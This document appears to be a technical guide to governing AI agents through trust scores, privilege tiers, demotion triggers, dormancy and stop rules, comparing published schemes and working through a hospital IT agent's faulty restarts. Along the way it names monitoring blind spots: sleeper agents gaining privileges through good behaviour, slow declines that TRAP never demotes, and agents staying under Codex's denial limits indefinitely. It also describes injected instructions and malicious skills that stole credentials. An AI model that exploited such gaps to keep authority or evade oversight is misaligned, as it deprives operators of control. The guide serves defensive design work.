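*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, describes the same software with four levels, called rings, that begin at 0, 400, 700 and 900 points. The five-tier table restricts an agent with 450 points to reading, while the rings give it standard tool access. The post also puts new agents in the lowest ring, below 400, while the guide starts most registered agents higher. Operators can change all of these numbers and need to decide which scheme their gate will follow.

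Approval is a separate rule in this software. The post's sample policy requires two people to approve any deletion or any write to a live system, with a 30-minute limit, and the rule has no condition based on the agent's score.

### AWS's four tiers

AWS builds approval and monitoring into the tiers themselves. Every new agent starts at T1, however well it performed in tests.

| Tier | Score | Actions | Approval and monitoring |
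|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with two tools visible | None specified |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well | A person approves high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify | The system flags anomalies for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access | Audit after the fact only |

AWS computes an agent's score over its last 50 actions and promotes the agent only if the score stays above the promotion threshold for an entire 50-action window. Because each score already covers 50 actions, the decision is based on nearly 100. The threshold is 5 points above the bottom of the new tier, so an agent needs 46 to enter T2, 76 to enter T3 and 96 to enter T4.

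AWS bases promotion on how many actions an agent completes, and a busy agent could complete 100 in a morning, all under the same conditions. Microsoft instead requires seven days of observation before a promotion. Neither company offers measurements to support its figure.

AWS enforces the tier with rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. In T1, one rule forbids every tool call that writes, executes or deletes. Promotion removes the rule and demotion restores it. In Cedar, one applicable prohibition overrides any number of permissions, so a permission granted by mistake elsewhere cannot let a T1 agent restart a server. The gateway between the agent and its tools also omits forbidden tools from the list it sends the agent, so the agent is unlikely to request them.

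AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that these rules sit outside the agent because language models don't reliably distinguish commands from data. Designers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted actor.

### Tiers that measure identity

Hood's draft for AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents, uses "tier" differently, to mean how well an agent's identity has been verified. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, hosts the draft as an individual submission and has not adopted it. The version of 30 October 2026 expires on 3 May 2027.

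Tier 1 is the highest tier, the reverse of AWS's numbering. An agent reaches Tier 1 if its owner proves control of an internet domain, if a public log contains the agent's founding record, or if the owner proves control of both a domain and a blockchain address. In Tier 2, an organisation claims the agent as its own without proof. Tier 3 agents are for experiments and may not run in production.

The draft forbids implementers from conflating this tier with the behaviour score. Hood contrasts a Tier 1 agent with a score of 0.30, whose identity is certain but whose conduct is poor, with a Tier 2 agent with a score of 0.85. Identity still limits what an agent may do, because a Tier 2 agent may only query documents and knowledge bases unless it obtains an additional certificate. The draft does not specify which behaviour scores should unlock which actions.

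*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a design for agents that work inside a web browser, shows why a verified identity is not enough. It labels each tool green, yellow or red based on its origin and observed behaviour, and a tool without a verified origin is always red. This rule does not stop an attacker who shares a trusted tool's origin, because every successfully registered tool receives a valid credential, and only the record of behaviour can expose the attacker's tool.

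Microsoft combines the two measures in one score. Credentials and a verified sponsor can earn an agent up to 150 of a possible 1000 points, which can be enough to move it from Standard to Trusted without any change in its conduct.

Hood also recommends that a gate use a score no more than 24 hours old for a read, five minutes old for a write and 30 seconds old for a payment. Such limits matter for any tier system. If the hospital recalculated its agent's tier once a night, all forty of Monday's restarts would go through before any of them affected the tier.

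### Discrete tiers or continuous containment

Two agents with 699 and 700 points have almost the same record but belong to different tiers. Trust-Adaptive Runtime Environments, which Huang and colleagues propose, tighten an agent's surroundings gradually instead. If $T_i(t)$ is the trust in agent $i$ at time $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the containment level is

$$L_i(t) = C_{\max}\,(1 - T_i(t)) + C_{\min}$$

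where $C_{\max}$ and $C_{\min}$ are the maximum and minimum levels. As trust falls, the agent may lose access to outside resources, face closer monitoring, need approval for sensitive operations and lose contact with other agents. (At zero trust the formula gives $C_{\max} + C_{\min}$, which is above the supposed maximum. Multiplying by $C_{\max} - C_{\min}$ instead would correct this.)

Huang and colleagues give no rule for turning a containment level into a particular restriction. Some restrictions come in degrees, such as the number of restarts allowed per hour or the share of actions that a person reviews. But an agent either can or cannot delete a database, so the gate still needs a cut-off for that action.

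Nipu and colleagues replace the tiers with a separate threshold for each privilege, and the gate rechecks every threshold at each step. A small fall in the score then removes one privilege at a time, whereas crossing a tier boundary might remove several. Staff find this system harder to follow, however. A technician who hears that an agent is on probation knows roughly what it can do, but would have to compare a score of 0.64 with a dozen thresholds to find out.

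A gate can combine the two approaches, with a few tiers for yes-or-no privileges and a sliding scale for quantities. The rings in mosiddi's post partly do this, since each sets limits on running time, memory, processor use and request rate.

### Trust per agent or per skill

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, attach trust to each skill an agent has, and not to the agent as a whole. Their position paper proposes four levels:

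- **Shadow:** the agent drafts an action but never executes it.
- **Assist:** a person approves each draft before the agent executes it.
- **Autonomous-sampled:** the agent acts, and a person checks a sample of its actions.
- **Full:** the agent acts freely, and auditors review the record later.

In one example, a sales agent assesses potential customers at the full level and negotiates contracts at the shadow level. Software may lower an agent's level after a serious decline in results, but only a person may raise it. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions remain restricted regardless of the agent's level in other skills.

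This suits the hospital agent, which has read thousands of logs but changed the configuration only twice. It could read logs at the full level while its configuration changes stay at shadow or assist. At the shadow level, staff can also compare an agent's drafts with what they did themselves, which builds up evidence about a skill before anyone trusts the agent to act. By contrast, an agent in AWS's T1 produces evidence from live work only about reading and listing.

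Other research supports the idea that one agent's skills can differ in quality. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents' skills, which are reusable packages of instructions or code, cites a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered the rates by 1.3 points. The survey also describes an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered an agent marketplace and stole passwords and keys. A skill's score should therefore apply only to one exact version of the package, or an attacker could replace the contents and keep the score.

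The main drawback is that each skill is judged on less evidence. If the hospital agent changes the configuration four times a month, it needs more than a year to fill one 50-action window for that skill, and by then the supplier may well have replaced the model. Larsen and Moghaddam have not tested their scheme, and they do not specify how an agent's results should move a skill between levels.

### What a delegated agent inherits

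Under Microsoft's rule, a helper starts with 70 per cent of its creator's score, so trust declines quickly along a chain. An agent with 900 points creates a helper with 630, which creates one with 441, then 309, then 216. With the moderate thresholds, the first helper could write data and send email. The other three could not write data, though even the fourth, in the Untrusted tier, could read it.

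The 70 per cent applies only at creation. The helper can then earn points of its own, and the guide has no rule that lowers the helper's score if its creator's score falls. Scope is a better safeguard than the starting score. According to mosiddi, an agent with read and write access can give a helper read access alone, but can never give it more access than the agent itself has.

AWS instead gives a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. If a T2 agent asks a T4 agent to change the configuration, the request is treated as T2, and a person has to approve it if it is high-risk. This prevents an agent with few privileges from using those of a more trusted agent. Demoting one agent near the top of a chain also restricts every action further down.

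Suresh and Gao attach the limits to the permission rather than the agent. A delegated permission keeps the same action and resource, can't last longer or cover more calls than the original, and allows fewer further delegations at each step. The gateway checks the whole chain of delegations before it runs the call.

Quadri's scheme gives an agent a higher risk score if it delegates to a high-risk agent, and a higher score calls for more oversight. An agent that sorts loan applications has no administrative tools, but it scores 61 out of 100, including 8 points for delegation. Without those 8 points it would fall from the "high" group to "medium". Adding them seems right, since an agent that can direct a dangerous tool through another agent is dangerous too.

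### Placing the hospital agent's privileges

An operator can assign a privilege to a tier by asking whether staff could undo the action and how far its effects would reach. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) similarly labels tools by where they act (locally, externally or on physical equipment), what they do (read, write or execute) and how sensitive they are. Sending an email counts as external and moderately sensitive, while changing a password counts as local but highly sensitive.

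The following is one possible arrangement for the hospital, using Microsoft's tier names.

| Privilege | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Lowest tier | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Nothing to undo, but the agent may disclose what it reads | Patients named in the logs | Probationary | Patient details removed |
| Open tickets | Yes, by closing them | Technical staff | Probationary | Daily limit |
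| Restart a service | No, but the interruption is usually short | Users of that service | Standard | Three per hour |
| Change configuration | Usually, if the gate saved the old setting | Everything that depends on the setting | Trusted | Old setting saved first |
| Delegate work | Not what the helper has already done | Everything the helper can reach | Verified Partner | Only privileges the agent holds |

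Opening a ticket is a write action, so Microsoft's table would not allow a Probationary agent to do it. The hospital has good reason to make an exception, because an agent that may no longer restart the reminder service should still be able to report that reminders have stopped.

Suppose the agent, in the Trusted tier, investigates slow bookings one night and makes the booking server record more detail in its logs. The change affects one setting and no patient records, and the gate has saved the old value. By four in the morning, the logs have filled the disk and the database can no longer store appointments. Restoring the setting does not empty the disk or recover the bookings that failed.

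The arrangement in the table allows this action without approval. AWS's checks before each call look for injected phrases, credentials, destructive commands and unusual tool use, and a request for more detailed logs would probably pass them. The software that mosiddi describes can reverse earlier steps when a later step fails, but here every step succeeds. Labeling the tool doesn't help either, because the same tool makes both harmless and harmful changes.

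The hospital would do better to consider the resource as well as the type of action. It could require approval for any change on the booking server, or let the gate restore the old setting after an hour unless a person confirms the new one. Neither rule uses the trust score, which would have been high that night.

### The case for fixed least privilege

If fixed rules handle the hospital's hardest case, an operator may wonder whether a trust score is needed. The alternative is to apply least privilege to each task, with permissions that expire when the task ends. Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy issues a permission that lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The policy requires a trust score of at least 0.8, but its checks on the purpose, the earlier steps and the origin of the recipient would work without the score.

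Their results are consistent with that view, because the tests did not isolate the score's effect. No attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded on AgentDojo or in the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions, although each result comes from a single run. Huang and colleagues add a way to stop planted instructions from surviving between tasks. For a high-risk task, the system builds a clean environment with a time-limited credential and destroys the environment afterwards.

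A fixed policy has other advantages. It treats the same request the same way every day, and an auditor can read it. Nobody has to label outcomes or calibrate thresholds. A false alarm can't demote a sound agent, and a sleeper agent can't gain privileges by behaving well for a month.

A fixed limit of three restarts an hour would have cut the forty restarts short. Short-lived credentials alone would not have stopped them, since the agent could have obtained a new credential each time. A score is more useful when errors are spread over several kinds of action. For example, two needless restarts, a wrong setting and a handful of misleading tickets might each stay within their limits but together point to a faulty update.

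Tiers also help an operator decide how much of each agent's work people should review. Suppose a company's agents make 200 configuration changes a month and each takes five minutes to review. Reviewing all of them takes nearly 17 hours, and reviewing one in ten takes less than two. A fixed policy can set the same sampling rate, but it doesn't show which agents have been reliable enough for lighter review or when to resume checking every change.

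Less review also gives a compromised agent more freedom. Nipu and colleagues build on experiments by Qi and colleagues, in which raising trust between agents increased both information exposure and agents' drift beyond their authority.

Tiers also complicate staffing, because each one divides the work differently between the agent and the staff. The hospital has to know who will restart services at night if the agent drops to Probationary. With one agent and five privileges, fixed limits and human approval for risky changes are probably enough. Tiers become more attractive when a company runs hundreds of agents and cannot review each one closely. Even then, a good score should reduce only human review and leave the fixed limits in place.

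## Rules for lowering an agent's tier

A tier table matches scores to privileges, but a separate rule must determine when an agent changes tiers. Suppose the hospital agent is in Microsoft's Trusted tier, which begins at 700 points, and its score slips to 690. The gate could demote it at once, wait a day in case the score recovers, or act only if the score fell suddenly. A complete rule specifies how far the score must fall, how fast and for how long, and how many tiers the agent then loses. In one simulation, a rule that immediately restricted agents that failed suddenly did no better than having no rule when agents failed gradually.

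### Level, speed and duration

A level trigger demotes an agent when its score falls below a fixed value. Suresh and Gao's gate compares each agent's score with two such values after every outcome. Under Microsoft's level triggers, when an agent falls below 500 points, its owner receives an alert and a person must review the case within 24 hours. Below 300, the software suspends all the agent's operations and alerts the security team, and the agent needs an investigation and a new registration.

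A level trigger responds to a low score regardless of the cause. In Microsoft's scheme, an agent starts losing two points a day after a week without activity. A Trusted agent with 710 points would therefore fall out of its tier on the thirteenth idle day without having done anything wrong.

A rate trigger demotes an agent when its score falls by more than a set amount between consecutive measurements. An agent that drops from 950 to 800 in an hour still has a good score, but a fall that steep suggests something has changed, such as its model or the text it is reading.

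Either trigger can misfire on a single bad reading, so some designers require the problem to last. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams in which people and AI systems share work, an agent loses a tier if its error rate exceeds the limit for two consecutive work cycles, or immediately if it makes a critical error. If a reliable agent has a one in ten chance of exceeding the limit in any cycle, and the cycles are independent, it has a one in a hundred chance of exceeding it in two given cycles in a row. Waiting for a second cycle protects the agent less when bad readings share a cause, such as a busy fortnight.

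Another way to measure duration is to count offences within a window. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) removes an agent from a team of language models if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 queries were violations. In its tests, this rule caught every malicious agent and removed no benign agent from teams that were not under attack. But the limit is very high. An agent that sends one message per query is removed only if 17 of its last 20 messages were violations. The sleeper in Li and colleagues' 100-turn run attacked in a fifth of its turns, so it would probably have stayed in the team.

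Hysteresis and dwell time stop an agent from flipping between tiers. With hysteresis, the threshold for regaining a tier is higher than the threshold for losing it. In *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), an agent moves from "Safe" to "Watch" when its score falls to 85 and returns only at 88. It moves from "Watch" to "Alert" below 70 and returns at 73. The software recalculates the score every minute by default, so without these gaps, a score that varied between 84 and 87 could change the agent's state many times an hour. The gap has to be wider than the ordinary noise in the score, because an agent whose score swings between 84 and 89 will still flip.

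Dwell time is the minimum time an agent must spend in one state before it can move to the next. It can slow movement in either direction, and which direction it slows matters greatly for safety. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies a dwell time to policy changes that loosen the rules for agents, while changes that tighten them take effect immediately. HAIF similarly requires at least three, five or eight cycles for each successive promotion, but lets any member of the team demote an agent without approval. The stated purpose is to counteract people's tendency to delegate too much too early.

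### The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy

Shihab and colleagues describe an asymmetric rule in enough detail to work through by hand. They call it the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. At each interval, the software combines three measurements into a readiness score:

$$g = 0.5\,T + 0.3\,S - 0.2\,R$$

$T$ is trust in the agent, $S$ is the stability of its operation and $R$ is the risk of the situation, each between 0 and 1. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the readiness scale into six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at the level that matches its readiness. After that, the software goes through these steps in order at every interval:

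1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new readiness, or stays where it is if it is already lower.
2. Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, the software adds one to a counter. When the counter reaches three, the agent rises one level and the counter returns to zero.
3. In every other case, the agent keeps its level and the counter returns to zero.

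Suppose the hospital agent has a trust score of 0.70, a stability of 0.80 and a risk of 0.20. Its readiness is 0.55, which puts it at level 3. After the faulty update, trust falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.60 and risk rises to 0.70. Readiness is now 0.24. The fall of 0.31 is well over the limit, so the agent goes straight to level 1.

If readiness returned to 0.55 at the next interval, the agent would still need three consecutive readings of at least 0.40 to reach level 2 and three more of at least 0.55 to reach level 3. The extra 0.05 is a form of hysteresis, and the three-reading requirement works much like a dwell time.

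Shihab and colleagues took these settings from an earlier study and did not calibrate them. One consequence is that no agent can reach level 5, the top level. Promotion to it requires a readiness of 0.85, but even an agent with full trust and stability and no risk only reaches 0.80.

### Sudden and gradual decline

The researchers tested TRAP on 100 synthetic traces, computer-generated sequences of trust, stability and risk values. The test involved no real agents, and the levels carried no actual permissions. Each trace had 40 stable intervals, 20 degraded intervals and 40 recovery intervals. At the start of the degraded phase, trust and stability dropped and risk rose, which lowered readiness by about 0.31 on average.

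TRAP was compared with a symmetric rule that requires three consecutive readings for a demotion as well as for a promotion. The symmetric rule also has a margin in both directions, so a reading counts towards demotion only if it is more than 0.05 below the bottom of the agent's level. TRAP lowered the agent's level in the same interval as the collapse, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. TRAP also granted its first promotion sooner, on average 10.7 intervals after recovery began, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. This difference came from about a third of the traces. In the rest, both rules promoted the agent at the same time.

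The return is faster under TRAP, but after recovery began, 55.5 per cent of its promotions came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0 per cent for the symmetric rule. When the researchers used risk as the only signal for TRAP's rule, the first promotion came after only 2.3 intervals, but 24 per cent of all promotions happened during the degraded phase.

A later experiment spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals and measured excess authority, the number of degraded intervals in which an agent's level was higher than its readiness justified.

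| Length of decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP lowers an agent's level only when readiness falls steeply between two readings, so it does very well in the first row and very badly in the others. If the hospital agent's readiness slid from 0.55 to 0.24 in ten equal steps, each drop would be 0.031. A demotion requires a drop of more than 0.10, so the agent would keep its level-3 authority indefinitely. In the simulation, only four of the 100 five-interval declines included a steep enough drop for TRAP to demote the agent. None of the longer declines did.

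(TRAP's figures fall as the decline gets longer, which the researchers had not predicted. The rule doesn't improve. When readiness falls more slowly, it takes longer to drop below the level the agent holds, so there are fewer intervals in which to have excess authority.)

The symmetric rule responds to every kind of decline, but slowly. It moves an agent down one level at a time, and its hysteresis margin, which adds stability, can leave an agent with more authority than its readiness justifies. For example, an agent with a readiness of 0.32 belongs at level 1, but one already at level 2 would stay there because its readiness must fall below 0.30 before it starts moving down.

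Lowering TRAP's limit of 0.10 would catch some slow declines, but not the slowest. A fall of 0.31 over 20 intervals averages about 0.015 per interval. In the simulation's stable phase, ordinary changes in risk could move readiness by up to 0.03 between readings, so a limit low enough to catch a decline that slow would also demote healthy agents. Limits of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 gave the same delays in the main test, but only because the sudden collapse exceeded all three.

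Shihab and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, adding a level trigger, so that an agent would lose authority after either a sharp fall or a low reading. This would stop an agent from keeping its authority forever. If the trigger used the same three readings and margin as the symmetric rule, an agent in gradual decline would probably still have excess authority for about ten intervals. A trigger without the margin would act sooner but cause more flipping.

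There is some evidence from real models that accumulating small deviations can reveal drift that individual steps hide. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied agents whose every step looked reasonable while the work as a whole moved away from the task. They first tried nine measures that score each step separately, and the best scored 73.5 per cent at separating normal steps from drifting ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

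Their own monitor uses a language model to describe each step in fixed fields. Ordinary code then scores how far the agent has moved from its assigned role, its goal and the available evidence, and accumulates these deviations over time. With the two larger monitoring models, its F1 score, which reflects both missed drifts and false alarms, was above 93 per cent in desktop, financial and clinical tasks. The monitor follows an agent through one task, but a tier system has to follow it for weeks, so the result supports accumulating deviations more than it supports any particular demotion rule.

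All of TRAP's figures come from one stream of random numbers and one model of how agents decline. TRAP also measures excess authority against its own readiness score, so the measure shows how closely a rule follows that score, not how much harm an agent could do. The failure under gradual decline doesn't depend on these choices, because it follows from the rule itself for any decline without a steep step.

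### Agents in the same condition at different levels

In TRAP, an agent's level depends partly on its previous level, so two agents with identical measurements can have different authority. For each of 50 conditions, Shihab and colleagues constructed different histories that ended in exactly that condition. The highest and lowest resulting levels were three apart in every case. For example, with a trust score of 0.68, a stability of 0.76 and a risk of 0.16, one history led to level 0 and another to level 3.

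They warn that such differences may not fade. For this pair, though, the published rule would close most of the gap. Readiness is 0.536, above the 0.25 needed for level 1 and the 0.40 needed for level 2. If conditions stayed the same, the lower agent would climb to level 2 within six intervals. It would then stop one level below the other agent, because level 3 requires 0.55.

At a lower readiness, two agents with the same score can stay further apart in level. Suppose agent A's readiness falls slowly from 0.55 to 0.24 and the agent keeps level 3, as TRAP allows. Agent B's readiness falls suddenly to 0.15, which puts the agent at level 0, and then recovers to 0.24, just short of the 0.25 it needs for promotion. A readiness of 0.24 corresponds to level 1, but neither agent will change level while its readiness stays there.

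Agent B's low level is useful because it reflects a recent serious failure. The agent's score has since recovered, but that doesn't show that anyone has found the cause. Scores that give most weight to recent conduct can recover quickly, so a short delay in raising the level gives staff time to investigate, even if it counts the failure a second time. Agent A's high level has no such justification, since the agent has kept its authority only because it declined slowly.

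A reasonable policy would therefore let an agent's history keep its level low for a limited time, but not keep it high once the agent's readiness has fallen. Shihab and colleagues suggest that the remembered level could fade under sustained stable conditions, but they have not tested this either. Staff also need to see the agent's current readiness beside its level, because under TRAP the level alone shows little about the agent's current condition.

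### Ericsson's six states

Sharma and colleagues take almost the opposite approach in their design for telecom tools. A tool's score starts at 100 and falls as penalties accumulate:

$$\text{score} = \max\Big(0,\ 100 - \sum_i w_i\,p_i\Big)$$

Each penalty $p_i$ runs from 0 to 100, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The penalties cover recommendations that drift from approved settings, access outside the tool's permitted scope, worse network performance after the tool's changes, inconsistent recommendations, and recent anomalies, whose penalty fades with time.

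In the example of the antenna program, the faulty update produces a drift penalty of 60. With a weight of 0.3, this lowers the score by 18 points to 82. A performance penalty of 40 with a weight of 0.25 takes off another 10, and an anomaly takes off 3. The score is then 69, just below the threshold for closer monitoring.

A single fault often triggers several penalties at once. To avoid counting it repeatedly, the software applies only the largest weighted penalty when several follow the same action within 60 seconds and concern the same equipment. In the simulation, this rule reduced unnecessary changes of state from 0.31 to 0.19 per event. The rule can also delay a demotion. If the drift and the loss of performance in the example had come from one action, the total penalty would have been 21 instead of 31, and the program would have kept full trust with a score of 79.

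The score moves a tool through six states:

| State | What the tool may do | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Possibly write and execute, under close monitoring | A critical violation (to Revoked) or more than five lesser anomalies (to Monitored) |
| Trusted | Everything within its scope | An anomaly, with a score below 70 |
| Monitored | The same, with closer monitoring | Repeated anomalies or a policy breach, with a score below 50 and at least 24 hours in this state |
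| Restricted | Read only | Continued violations or an operator's decision, with a score below 20 and at least 4 hours in this state |
| Revoked | Nothing | An operator confirms permanent removal |
| Deregistered | Nothing | – |

To become trusted again, a monitored tool needs a period free of anomalies and a score of 80, which is ten points above the threshold for losing trusted status (a hysteresis gap). Sharma and colleagues present all these values as illustrations, and operators can change them.

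The dwell times are meant to keep a brief problem, such as a performance dip during planned maintenance, from shutting down a useful tool. If the score recovers before the time is up, the software cancels the pending demotion. Going from Trusted to Revoked takes at least 28 hours, which Sharma and colleagues describe as a guaranteed window for operators to intervene.

### A sudden collapse

Suppose a trusted tool's score falls from 80 to 10 in one reading. This crosses the thresholds for monitoring, restriction and revocation, but the software lowers the tool by only one state, to Monitored. The tool can still write and execute. It becomes read-only after 24 hours and loses all access no sooner than four hours after that.

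Sharma and colleagues want to prevent a single catastrophic penalty from making an agent skip the intermediate states, and they count the absence of such jumps among the design's safety properties. In their example, however, the antenna program made 847 configuration changes in 72 hours. At that rate, it would make about 280 more during the 24-hour wait.

The 24-hour wait starts when a tool enters the Monitored state, so it has less effect when the tool declines slowly. A tool that drifts from 69 to 49 over three days has already completed the wait and can be restricted as soon as it falls below 50. Ericsson's design can therefore respond promptly to a gradual decline, which TRAP misses, but it is slow after a collapse, when TRAP responds at once.

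It also treats new and established tools oddly. A tool in the Learning state loses all access immediately after a critical violation, but a trusted tool that commits the same violation keeps working and may not even drop to the Monitored state. Under the example's weights, access outside the permitted scope can lower a tool's score by at most 25 points. A tool with a perfect score could therefore access equipment without permission, keep at least 75 points and remain trusted, unless the software applied a further penalty.

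The design has two partial remedies. First, when the antenna program enters the Monitored state, the other company's agent receives a notification and stops using the program's recommendations. This limits the damage but depends on that agent, because the program itself can still act. Second, an operator can change the policy, which overrides the dwell times and moves the program through several states at once, but someone with the authority to do this would have to be awake at three in the morning.

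The simulation doesn't show how often the 24-hour wait would cause harm. Each simulated event lowered a tool's score by 10 to 30 points, so no single event caused a collapse of this size.

### Which rule suits which failure

If an attacker took over the hospital agent and had it copy patient records, Microsoft's quarantine rule would stop it at the first detected anomaly, but under Ericsson's rules it could continue for a day. The faulty update is a milder case, but at the morning's rate of forty restarts in four hours, it would cause 240 in a day. A fixed limit of three restarts an hour would reduce this to 72, which is still far too many for a booking service.

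Immediate quarantine has the opposite weakness, because it can isolate a sound agent. A burst of activity counts as an anomaly, and a sound agent may produce one whenever several services fail together. Microsoft's guide is also unclear about which anomalies are severe enough for quarantine. Its instructions call for quarantine after any detected anomaly, but its scoring rules have separate deductions for an ordinary anomaly and a "quarantine trigger". Operators have to settle this before relying on the rule.

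Waiting to lower an agent's tier makes sense when more evidence is likely to arrive and the agent can do little harm in the meantime. For example, it makes sense to wait after a small rise in misfiled tickets, because a few more days of data will show whether the rise was chance, and staff can correct the tickets. An attempt to read the payroll justifies lowering the tier immediately, because a single attempt is clear evidence that something is wrong and staff cannot undo a disclosure.

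A gate can also restrict an agent's privileges first, then use a waiting period to determine who handles the problem. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), the software classifies a halt by how long the agent's measured drift stays above a threshold. If the drift falls back within a set period, the halt is transient and an automatic recovery process handles it. If the drift stays above the threshold for the whole period, the halt is persistent and passes to an authority outside the software that runs the agent. That software may not adjust its own baseline to clear the halt.

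This would improve Ericsson's design with few drawbacks. A tool whose score collapsed could become read-only immediately, and the 24 hours could be the delay before revocation, which is much harder to reverse. Operators would still have time to investigate, but any service that needs the changes the tool makes would have to manage without them.

### How many privileges to remove

A demotion can cover all of an agent's work or only the part that went wrong. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for network operations, lowers an agent's trust level only for the category of incident in which its failure rate exceeds a limit within a time window. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) does the same for individual skills and, like Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, requires a person to authorise any promotion.

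After Monday's failures, a narrow demotion would stop the hospital's agent from performing restarts but still let it read logs and open tickets. Staff would lose less help than under a full demotion, and the agent would keep producing evidence about its other skills. But a faulty model update or a hidden instruction can affect every skill, and a separate trigger for each skill would respond only after that skill had failed. The hospital therefore also needs a trigger based on the combined record, and it should demote the whole agent when several skills decline together or when staff suspect an attack.

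## Dormancy: when an agent is stopped and what stops with it

A demoted agent is still allowed to do some work, but a dormant agent is allowed none. In Khan and Syed's notation, a dormant agent's usable permissions $E_i(t)$ are the empty set, while its original grant $D_i$ stays on file. They compute $E_i(t)$ separately for each chain of delegation, so an agent working for two others can lose all access in one task and stay active in the other. It is dormant only when $E_i(t)$ is empty for every chain.

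An empty permission set blocks the agent's next request, but it does not stop a restart the agent scheduled yesterday or a helper it created an hour ago. A full definition of dormancy therefore needs a second condition, that nothing the agent has already started can still change a live system. Microsoft's guide provides for the first condition but has no rule for the second.

### Dormancy and the states around it

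| State | What the agent may still do | How the state ends |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Some of its former actions | Promotion |
| Read-only restriction | Read live records | Promotion |
| Sandboxing | Run inside an enclosed environment | Someone releases it |
| Pause | Nothing until a condition is met | The task continues where it stopped |
| Dormancy | Nothing on live systems | A person or a rule restores the agent |
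| Permanent revocation | Nothing | It doesn't |
| Replacement | Nothing, and a fresh copy does its work | The old copy doesn't return |
| Inactivity | Everything its tier allows | The next task arrives |

The published names for these states don't reliably show which ones are dormancy. Microsoft's quarantine is dormancy in the sense used here. Suresh and Gao's sandboxing is too, because a sandboxed agent has no privileges left. The Ericsson design's "Revoked" state also qualifies, since it becomes permanent only when an operator deregisters the tool. DynaTrust replaces an agent instead of making it dormant, by disconnecting it and starting a clean copy.

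Khan and Syed's "jail" mode is closer to a real sandbox. A jailed agent might read approved diagnostic material but not write, publish or delegate. The mode only restricts permissions, so isolating the agent's process requires separate sandbox software. Microsoft suspends agents that score below 300 points, which is also a borderline case because a suspended agent has to register again and then starts with a new agent's score.

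*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as holding an agent at one step, with its state saved, until a condition is met or a time limit runs out. The agent then continues from the same step. This is useful when a gate needs a few seconds to recheck a risky call, but a suspected attacker should not regain access just because a timer has expired. Pausing may also be hard in practice. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, examined five widely used agent systems and found none that documents a way to suspend a live run. The systems fully or partly support resuming a saved session instead.

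### A low score or one severe event

Under Microsoft's playbook, an agent goes dormant if its score is below 300 points or if an anomaly triggers the quarantine rule. In quarantine, a kill switch stops the agent at once, the software exports the agent's full audit trail, and only a person can reinstate it.

The floor of 300 is hard to reach through misconduct alone. Valid credentials and a verified sponsor are worth 150 points, so an agent that began with a perfect score would need something like twenty policy violations, five anomalies and five ordinary failed tasks to fall to 275. The quarantine rule would normally stop it long before then. The floor mostly affects agents that start low, such as an unregistered agent that the software discovers running, which receives 200 points.

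An operator also has to make sure the gate enforces the floor. Microsoft's moderate thresholds require 200 points to read data, and its permissive thresholds require 100. If the gate only compares scores with these thresholds, an agent with 250 points could go on reading patient records even though it should be suspended under the playbook. Only the conservative thresholds, which require 300 points for reading, are consistent with the playbook.

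Some events justify a stop even though the agent has done nothing wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists triggers for revoking an agent's authority, including leaked credentials, poisoned memory, detected injections, abnormal patterns of calls, and a changed prompt or model. A score can't reflect a new model until the model has acted. If the hospital's supplier replaces the agent's model over a weekend, every score-based rule would allow Monday's forty restarts to begin. A rule that keeps the agent dormant until staff have tested it would prevent them.

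### Repeated refusals

Deployed coding agents use stop rules, and their developers publish the limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews requests by Codex, the company's coding agent, to act outside its sandbox. Codex aborts its current turn (its work on the user's latest message) after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials. A review that times out does not count as a denial, because a slow review is not evidence against the agent.

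Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar limit with a different consequence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated classifier that checks tool calls in the user's place. After the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Tolerating a few denials makes sense because a denial is often harmless. OpenAI found that in its internal use, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. A rule that stopped the agent at its first denial would have interrupted that work.

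Under Codex's limits, an agent that receives nine denials in every 50 reviews, never three in a row, can continue indefinitely. Such an agent would eventually reach Claude Code's limit of twenty total denials, but so could a sound agent in a long session. If the classifier wrongly blocked one in a hundred of its calls, it would reach twenty after about 2,000 calls.

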